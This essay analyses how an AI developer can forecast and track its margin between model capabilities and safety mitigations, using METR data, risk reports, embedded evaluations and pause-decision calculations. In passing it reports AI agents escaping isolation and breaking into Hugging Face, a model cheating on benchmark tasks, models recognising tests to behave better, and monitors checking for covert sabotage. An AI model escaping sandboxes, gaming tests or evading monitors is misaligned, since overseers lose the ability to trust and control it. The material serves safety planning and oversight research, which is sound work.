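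A simplified version needs only three numbers. Suppose AI makes coding $u$ times as fast, and $u - 1$ grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that $u$ is 2 today, that $u - 1$ doubles every five months, and that $u$ will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. For $u - 1$ to grow from 1 to 19 takes $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2, doublings. This takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from staff surveys at Anthropic, the calculation gives November 2027.

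The full model also simulates compute, human labour and the growing skill of AI systems at choosing which experiments to run. It assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so it leaves out any deliberate slowdown. It also assumes that a single number can describe capability, although the AI Futures Project says that using training compute in this way "seems increasingly fraught". The same doubt applies to any margin measured in doublings of effective compute.

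The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In August, Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown errors. A developer could adapt such a simulation to run until models reach the failure point, and should also widen the result to allow for unknown errors.

In August, the group set the model's key capability level by three methods, using time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three by judgement, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if the methods were independent.

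Less than three months later, METR published its estimate for Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

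They then forecast a later milestone, when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. These forecasts span more than a year, which is longer than the hypothetical developer's margin of three doublings would last if its mitigations do not improve.

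### Why mitigations are harder to forecast

These methods all estimate $v$. Forecasting $f$ is harder, partly because there are few comparable results. Many models have been run on the same capability tests, but a developer may replace a filter after a few months and test the new one against different attacks. Under METR's draft policy, developers would publish targets for measures such as the robustness of safeguards and the time taken to respond to a jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's refusals). They would also publish a security roadmap with projected dates for reaching each level of protection. If they reported against the same targets for several years, forecasters could extrapolate from the results.

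Attackers are another difficulty because, unlike the problems in a mathematics benchmark, they adapt. They study a model's mitigations and keep whatever works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests for misuse work only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A developer may manage this against amateurs, especially if it tests versions of the model that outsiders can't get. This will be much harder against a well-funded state, whose abilities the developer can only guess at. If attackers wore down the invented developer's mitigations by one doubling a year, its margin would shrink from 12 months to nine.

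Mitigations can also fail all at once. A sandbox may hold for a year and then fail the day a model finds a flaw in it, with no earlier decline to extrapolate. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An average value of $f$ is little help in predicting a failure like that. It would be better to treat sudden failure as a separate risk, with its own probability for each month.

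Test results can mislead if models recognise tests and behave better in them, or hide what they can do. Alignment scores could then rise even as alignment training got worse, and a forecaster would get even the sign of $f$ wrong. Barnett and Thiergart consider two ways to address this. Further training can force a model to show an ability, but only if humans can supply examples of it. They can't do that for abilities beyond their own. Testers can also give a model an apparent opportunity to do harm unobserved. Harmful behaviour would be important evidence, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the trap.

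AI labour could push $f$ up as well. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that autonomously beat human experts on an AI safety research problem. They expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other more easily in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines, while viruses spread by themselves.

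The hypothetical developer could gain several months if AI also speeds up mitigation work. Suppose the pace of capability growth doubles every year and mitigations gain one doubling every eight months. The margin of three doublings then lasts 12.5 months. If AI speeds up mitigation work as much as capability work, the margin lasts 15.1 months. If AI also cuts the lead time from six months to four, the developer has two more months to spare.

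Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI speeds up safety research at a frontier company. A developer should therefore include the case where AI speeds up safety research in its range, but leave it out of the low end, which it uses for planning. It could replace its guess about the speedup with evidence by recording how long its own mitigations take with and without AI help.

### How past forecasts fared

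Forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and other people's with about 18 months of results:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
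| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

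In Todd's comparison, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so models can score close to zero on a benchmark only a few doublings before they master it. A developer could misread a test of dangerous abilities in the same way. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that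 his forecasts have been more accurate since.

Even people close to the measurements have been surprised. In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon at 50% reliability was about five hours, a METR researcher forecast that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours in February, and the researcher raised the December forecast to over 100 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and going to 100 takes 4.3, so the revised forecast implied nearly twice the original pace.

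Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, possibly reaching eight-hour time horizons by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before. Jurkovic, one of METR's reviewers of Anthropic's risk report, has revised forecasts in both directions. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* assumed a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Jurkovic moved to the end of 2029 in February 2026 because the predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. Nine months later, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, if nobody slows development down.

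The AI Futures Project's published revisions show how one group's forecasts change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described AI taking over AI research during 2027, which the group then considered the most likely year, although its median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%.

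AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, after only three months of new evidence. Their forecasts moved by more than a year partly because they had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

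The overall score also hid a large error in the quantity that matters most for acceleration. A critique on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own February estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the amount the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. By November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change came from better evidence, but a developer that had relied on the February figure would have planned for far too slow a pace.

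Newer forecasts are becoming harder to score because models are nearing the limits of the tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks. In June, METR could not produce a robust time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At a doubling time of 131 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress.

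The forecast also depends on the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, time horizons for software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas will be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. A developer therefore needs to estimate how reliable an ability must be to become dangerous. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need far less than 50% reliability, while a model trying to sabotage its developer unnoticed may need much more.

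### Whether tests can support a forecast

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2024 that tests could not reliably forecast what future models would be able to do. They start from the elicitation gap in tests of current models. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. When other researchers built better software around the model, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts. If each doubling of effective compute adds 12 points to a score, as in the earlier example, the 66-point gain on the first attempt equals 5.5 doublings, while the invented developer reserves one.

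A forecast must also assume that some milder, measurable ability will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for the developer to respond. An alert threshold works only if this happens. Barnett and Thiergart discuss the safety buffer as an example of this assumption and describe two ways it could fail. The gap between the two abilities could be shorter than expected, so that the dangerous one arrives between tests, though more frequent testing would help with this. A single advance could also produce both abilities at once, in which case no testing schedule would give a warning.

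They consider this most serious for misalignment. If a model suddenly becomes useful to weapon-makers, a thorough test after training can still catch the change before release. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before that test. They conclude that tests can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that waiting for tests to reveal a problem is unsafe.

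Some later evidence supports them. METR could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities or reliably estimate those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Warnings can also come late. Almost four months passed before METR published its doubts about whether Anthropic's mid-July models were still below the early warning threshold. In that time, the hypothetical developer would have used up nearly one of its three doublings.

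Other evidence suggests that their conclusion is too strong, at least for general capability. Whitfill and colleagues found a fairly regular relationship between compute and time horizons. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted the overall pace to within about 30% over its first 16 months, and Todd's forecasts became more accurate once he followed the recent trend. A developer only needs a forecast whose errors are small enough for the buffer to absorb.

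But none of those successes concerned an ability like covert sabotage, which determines when the safeguards fail. To use a forecast of general capability, a developer has to assume that the dangerous ability will rise with it, and Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies in full to that assumption. A projection can give a reasonable idea of how fast a developer is using up its margin, but it can't prove that the developer had a margin at the start.

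### How far ahead a projection is useful

The time over which a projection stays useful depends on how quickly its errors grow. The next table shows how many of the invented developer's three doublings remain in each case, with no improvement in mitigations:

| Months from now | Constant pace | Speed doubles every year | Speed doubles every 6 months | One doubling every 2 months already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
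| 3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −3 |

After three months, the cases differ by less than one doubling, and most of that difference comes from uncertainty about today's pace. They differ by 1.5 doublings after six months and by 3.5 after a year, which is more than the developer's starting margin. Errors of this size are realistic, since the METR researcher's January forecast implied about half the pace of the forecast that replaced it a month later. The table leaves out uncertainty about the failure point, which exists from the first day.

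Based on this record, a developer moving at this speed can project its margin usefully for about three months and very roughly for six. A twelve-month projection can still help it decide which mitigations to start first, but can't show that any margin will remain. A developer progressing half as fast could project about twice as far ahead, because it would take twice as long to go through the same number of doublings.

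The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should reduce its uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress turned out slower than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years.

The hypothetical developer needs up to eight months to find out that it needs a stronger mitigation and then build it. It can't forecast that far ahead with any confidence, so it has to start work on some mitigations before a projection can show whether it will need them.

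## Tracking the margin and noticing that it has shrunk

A developer whose projections stay useful for about three months has to redo them at least that often. It can keep the numbers in a working record with one row for each mitigation. No developer appears to publish such a record. The example below shows one row, laid out vertically, for the second invented developer, whose effective compute doubles every four months. The mitigation is an AI monitor that reads records of the coding agents' work and looks for hidden tasks. The developer's failure point depends on this monitor.

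| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumed failure point | 4 doublings above today's model, the low end of an estimate of 4 to 6 |
| Latest evidence | Caught 392 of 400 planted tasks (98%) this month |
| Spare margin today | 1 doubling at the current pace |
| Projected margin in three months | Median −0.8 doublings, range −2.5 to 0.25, with a 40% chance of being above zero |
| Lead time for a stronger monitor | 6 months; past projects took 4 to 9 |
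| Owner | Head of monitoring, with a named deputy |
| Expiry date | Two months from now, when the next tests are due |
| Events that force an early review | Catch rate below 95%; doubling time below 2.7 months; a new kind of access for agents; a serious task that the monitor missed |

The projected margin uses the four cases and probabilities from the previous section. At a constant pace, the developer would still have a quarter of a doubling to spare in three months. In the other cases the spare margin would be negative, because faster progress shrinks the gross margin and enlarges the buffer. The spare margin is positive today, but given these probabilities the developer should start building the stronger monitor now.

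Once the expiry date passes, the developer should treat the monitor as unproven until someone tests it again, because a safeguard can fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the AI filters that screen for misuse, that it had not noticed earlier. It then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. At the invented developer's pace, models gain 2.75 doublings in eleven months. Checks every two months would have given five chances to find the gap.

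The owner needs the authority to start a review, and somebody outside the owner's team should check the entry. Few companies have written this into their safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit.

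### Signs of a shrinking margin

Some signs should change the estimate before the next full round of tests:

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than forecast | Reduce the gross margin and, if the pace may last, shorten the doubling time |
| Scores approach a test's maximum | Enlarge the reserve for test error, and find a harder test |
| Better prompting or tools add more than they used to | Enlarge the reserve for the elicitation gap |
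| Models recognise more tests | Give less weight to good behaviour in tests |
| Monitors miss more, or read less of the work | Move the failure point nearer |
| A near miss | Recheck the assumption that failed, in every row that relies on it |
| Mitigations arrive late | Lengthen the lead time by the usual overrun |

Faster progress is the hardest of these to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers why Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the trend on coding tasks. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount that it could not repeat. Models might also be learning general skills that make further progress easier, or AI might be speeding up the company's research. A fluke leaves the margin as it was. A one-off increase in compute uses up some of the margin, but the old pace then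 returns. If either of the last two explanations is right, the margin has shrunk and the doubling time is also shorter. Until the developer knows which explanation is right, it should plan for the shorter doubling time, because starting a mitigation too early does much less harm than finishing it too late.

In this case the faster pace lasted. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump after seeing newer, unreleased models. Anyone who waited for that evidence would have spent months planning with the wrong doubling time.

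A test becomes less precise as scores approach its maximum, which is when the developer needs precision. On the earlier test of 100 tasks, the error at a score of 50% was worth about 0.8 doublings either way. At 95%, another doubling adds only about two points, so the error grows to about 1.8 doublings. That increase of about one doubling would use up the invented developer's whole spare margin, even if the model had not improved. Anthropic's August report acknowledged this kind of loss. Its best task-based tests had saturated, and although the company still judged that it had not met its threshold for automated research, SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

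Monitoring can weaken even if the monitor's test score doesn't fall. If the monitor catches 98% of the hidden tasks it reads but reads only 80% of the agents' work, it catches about 78% overall. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI systems produce more work to review, while the company may employ fewer people who understand it. The developer should therefore record the share of work the monitor reads alongside its catch rate.

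### When models recognise tests

Test recognition is a measurement problem as well as a behavioural one. Suppose the invented developer runs 10,000 tests on each of two models and counts how often each model attempts a hidden task. It also uses the models' written reasoning to estimate how often each recognised that it was being tested. For simplicity, assume neither model attempts the task when it recognises a test.

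| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it recognised | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Hidden tasks it attempted | 60 | 30 |
| Rate over all tests | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Rate over tests it did not recognise | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The overall rate halves, although the newer model is more likely to attempt a hidden task when it thinks the situation is real.

The last row's correction for recognition is uncertain, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the tests it fails to recognise may differ from real work in other ways. If the developer cannot estimate the recognition rate, it should stop counting good behaviour in those tests as a reason to extend the margin.

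Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the organisation's joint work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. It also found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a task's grader preferred over what the user had asked for. This makes test recognition more worrying, because a model that favours the grader's preferences has more reason to detect when it is being graded.

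Making tests more realistic helps for a while, but a better model may recognize those as tests too. The developer can also examine records of the model's ordinary, unstaged work inside the company. That work offers few opportunities for serious harm, so the records can supplement staged tests but not replace them.

### Scoring old projections

A developer that revises its projections every few months soon has enough of them to check. For a forecast given as a range, a standard method adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

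$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d.$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range, $\alpha$ is the probability left outside it, and $d$ is the distance from the outcome to the range, or zero if the outcome fell inside. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the developer gave an 80% range of 0.5 to 1.5 doublings for the next three months, and its models gained 1.7. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the score is $1.0 + 10 \times 0.2 = 3$. A range of 0.5 to 2 would have scored 1.5, and a range of 0 to 5 would have scored 5. The method therefore penalises both false precision and ranges too wide to plan with.

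Over many forecasts, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges. If fewer do, the developer should widen the ranges in its next forecasts. If models usually beat the median forecast, the developer should also raise the median. A single surprise in training can shift all of a model's test results, so ten tests of one model are not ten independent checks.

A developer can check only some parts of a projected margin against what happened. It eventually learns how fast its models improved, how long a mitigation took to build, and whether the monitor caught as much as expected. It never observes the point at which the safeguards fail unless something goes badly wrong. It can get closer by forecasting how well the current monitor will do against a model one doubling stronger, then running that test when the model exists. It needs to do this even if its forecasts of pace have been accurate.

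In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has published one forecast about its safety work that others can compare with the outcome. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of having an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company finished on October 6, 2026, after about seven and a half months instead of more than ten. It compared the method with bug bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

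This is useful but limited evidence about lead time. Anthropic judged its own success, and better testing strengthens a filter only after someone fixes the flaws found. The company had also expressed "moderate confidence", which nobody can score. If it had given a 70% chance of meeting the date, readers could have compared that figure with its record on other goals.

Staff need to write down their forecast before anyone sees the test result. Suppose the invented developer's last model scored 52% on a large test, and its staff expect half a doubling of progress, so they forecast 58%. The next model scores 64%, which implies a full doubling in two months. Because they recorded their forecast, the staff have to explain why progress was twice as fast as they expected. Otherwise, they may remember having expected a score in the low sixties, or decide that the new test questions were easy. They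 should also write down in advance what they will do at each score, because it is easiest to reinterpret a threshold when a model has just crossed it.

Recorded forecasts also show experts' errors. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, far less than METR found. Because Greenblatt gave a number, others can measure how far off he was, which they couldn't do with someone's recollection of having predicted the speedup.

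### A trigger based on expected models

Anthropic's policy allows a forecast to trigger a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the company's threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

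Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show its view changing within about two weeks. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. By then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the November 10 statement was about where the research is heading, not about a single model.

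There is a strong case for such a trigger, because benchmarks measure research that has already taken place, and a developer that waits for them to confirm a faster pace loses part of its lead time. The invented developer's spare margin reaches zero when the pace is one and a half times today's. In the previous section's four cases, that happens after seven months, after three and a half months, immediately, or never. A trigger based on the observed pace would use up most of the seven months' warning in the first case. If the developer had promised to act whenever it saw at least a 20% chance of reaching that pace within eight months, it would act today, because it puts the chance at 60%.

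That rule includes a probability and a date, but Anthropic's announcement has neither. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. Because Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, outsiders cannot score them later, and a company could use the same freedom to delay declaring that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could solve most of this by giving an evaluator a dated forecast and publishing it after the outcome is known.

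The trigger may also have given little advance warning. On November 6, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. If Cotra is right, the rule was meant to look ahead but triggered only after the threshold had been crossed. Some of the disagreement could come from the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and Brinsa points out that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

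### What the August risk report left out

The dispute over Anthropic's August report began with its estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which fell just below the threshold of two. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was slightly below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought that the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

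METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The public sentence was therefore probably true, but it still misled readers because it reported a close and uncertain call as a plain negative.

For a safety buffer, the difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters. At either factor, the hypothetical developer would be about one doubling short of the buffer it needs and should have started responding long before. A developer can reasonably tie a commitment to a threshold, but its working record should include the estimate, its range, and the chance that the true value is above the threshold.

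Outside review also improved the evidence in this episode. In its May review of Anthropic's previous report, METR criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and recommended that the company report more leading indicators. The August report included such indicators, and METR used one to show that the report's wording was too reassuring.

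### What outside assessors can add

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover all of its uses. An outsider with access only to the model can't check these procedures, and the tests they can run are less reliable when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

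METR's September work on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how restricted the older kind of assessment can be. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

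The longer assessment of Anthropic's research pace went much deeper. METR learned, for example, when each model became available to most of the company's staff. Those dates let an assessor include models that the public never sees, and Brinsa calls the dates some of the most useful information in the study. But METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

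In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access its own employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the measures that control them or their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

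Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to start in early December. Transluce's staff can use at least one internal-only model, read raw reasoning and study safety case documents. They take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each of them and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but the complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

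That last restriction matters most for a safety buffer. Internal-only models are often a company's most capable and therefore the closest to the failure point. The public will learn how well OpenAI's tests work on models further from that point. The committee will see the unpublished results and can demand changes, but the public won't know how large a margin it saw.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing", which a list of known assumptions can't include. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to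 speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The verdict in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is fair: the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, but the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

Speed is another limit. At one doubling every four months, the invented developer would use up its spare margin by the end of a four-month assessment. An assessor that reported only at the end would describe a model that the developer had already replaced. It would help more by raising an alarm as soon as it found that an assumption had failed.

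Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A working record would supply those claims. The invented developer could give an assessor the whole record and let it choose which rows to test, without warning their owners. To test the monitor, the assessor could plant its own hidden tasks, check how much of the agents' work the monitor reads, and compare the planned lead time with the dates of earlier projects.

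## Deciding whether to continue, pause or halt

When a developer learns that its safety buffer is gone, someone has to decide how much work to stop. Few companies have committed to an answer in advance. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on whether they contained a clear policy of stopping development when mitigations fall short. Four companies scored 50%, the highest mark, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some cases. Many frameworks also left it unclear who would make the final decision.

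### The options between full speed and a halt

A developer has at least six possible responses, and each leaves some danger in place:

| Response | What changes | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a condition | Training goes on but stops if a named test fails | Models keep approaching the failure point, and the test may miss the problem |
| Restrict internal use | Staff stop using the newest models for some work | Training can still produce a more dangerous model |
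| Slow research | Capability research gets less compute or weaker AI help | Models still reach the failure point, only later |
| Pause one kind of training | For example, large reinforcement learning runs stop | Other training and better tools still add capability |
| Pause all frontier training | Nobody at the company trains a stronger model for a time | Existing models stay in use, thieves can still copy them, and rivals continue |
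| Halt | The same, with no resumption planned | The same, and the developer also gives up the benefits of safer future models |

A more drastic response is not always better. If the hypothetical developer's monitor starts missing hidden tasks in the code that agents write, restricting the agents' use deals with the danger the same day, whereas pausing training lets them keep writing code.

Governments could also impose some of these responses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for American regulators. The simplest is a pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. It would be fairly easy to enforce, but a company could stockpile training data beforehand, and its staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

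A milder rule would reserve, for instance, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make companies publish what they do with the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then be using its own compute to help its competitors. Regulators could instead ban the use of the newest models for AI research, which would slow progress most when models are improving fastest.

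The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors, if regulators could run it well. A company could meet the limit without slowing down, for instance by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving or by choosing a safer design that costs more to run.

### A cut-off for pausing

Suppose $q$ is the probability that mitigations fail before a response is ready, $L$ is the loss if they do, and $C$ is the cost of a pause that would prevent it. A developer that continues can expect to lose $qL$, so it should pause when

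$$qL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%.

At today's pace, the second hypothetical developer's three remaining doublings will take 12 months, and it needs eight months to respond. This four-month margin does not show that continuing is safe, because the rule depends on the chance of failure within eight months, which a median forecast of 12 months does not give.

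Suppose the time to failure follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that cannot be negative and that forecasters tend to get wrong by a multiple, such as half or double. With a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of $\sigma$,

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(8/12)}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.405}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

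| Log standard deviation | 80% range for the failure date | Chance of failure within 8 months | Expected loss from continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.3 to 15.5 months | 2% | 0.4 times the cost of pausing | Continue |
| 0.5 | 6.3 to 22.8 months | 21% | 4.2 times the cost of pausing | Pause |

The two forecasts have the same median but support opposite decisions. The developer can justify continuing only if the log standard deviation is below about 0.25, which means placing the failure date between about 8.7 and 16.5 months away with 80% confidence. Forecasters of AI progress have often moved their medians by more than that in a few months, so the wider forecast is more realistic.

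When the median failure date is later than the response time, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for a pause, because a wider spread makes failure more likely before the response is ready. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason for managers to reject one. The developer could also shorten its response time. With the wider forecast, cutting it from eight months to five would lower the chance of failure in that time to 4%, just under the cut-off.

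### How long to pause

The simple rule assumes that a pause removes the danger. If it only lowers the probability of failure from $q_0$ to $q_1$, it is worth the cost when

$$(q_0 - q_1)L > C.$$

Suppose the developer stops frontier training but keeps building its stronger mitigation. After a pause of $k$ months, it needs only $8-k$ more months when training restarts. If a four-month pause costs a twentieth of the loss, each month costs the equivalent of 1.25 percentage points of risk. With the wider forecast, the result is:

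| Months of pause | Chance of failure before the response is ready | Points gained from the last month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | – |
| 1 | 14.1% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.1 |

The pause is worth extending to four months but not to five. If work on the mitigation also stops, the chance stays at 20.9% however long the pause lasts, so even one month is a waste. This calculation includes only the danger from stronger models. Any danger from models already in use would continue during the pause.

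### When nobody can price the loss

A ratio of 20 is a reasonable guess for a data breach or a costly accident. For a catastrophe that kills or disempowers everyone, the ratio depends on whose interests count.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching one immediately, with a probability $x$ of killing everyone, then raises their life expectancy if $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

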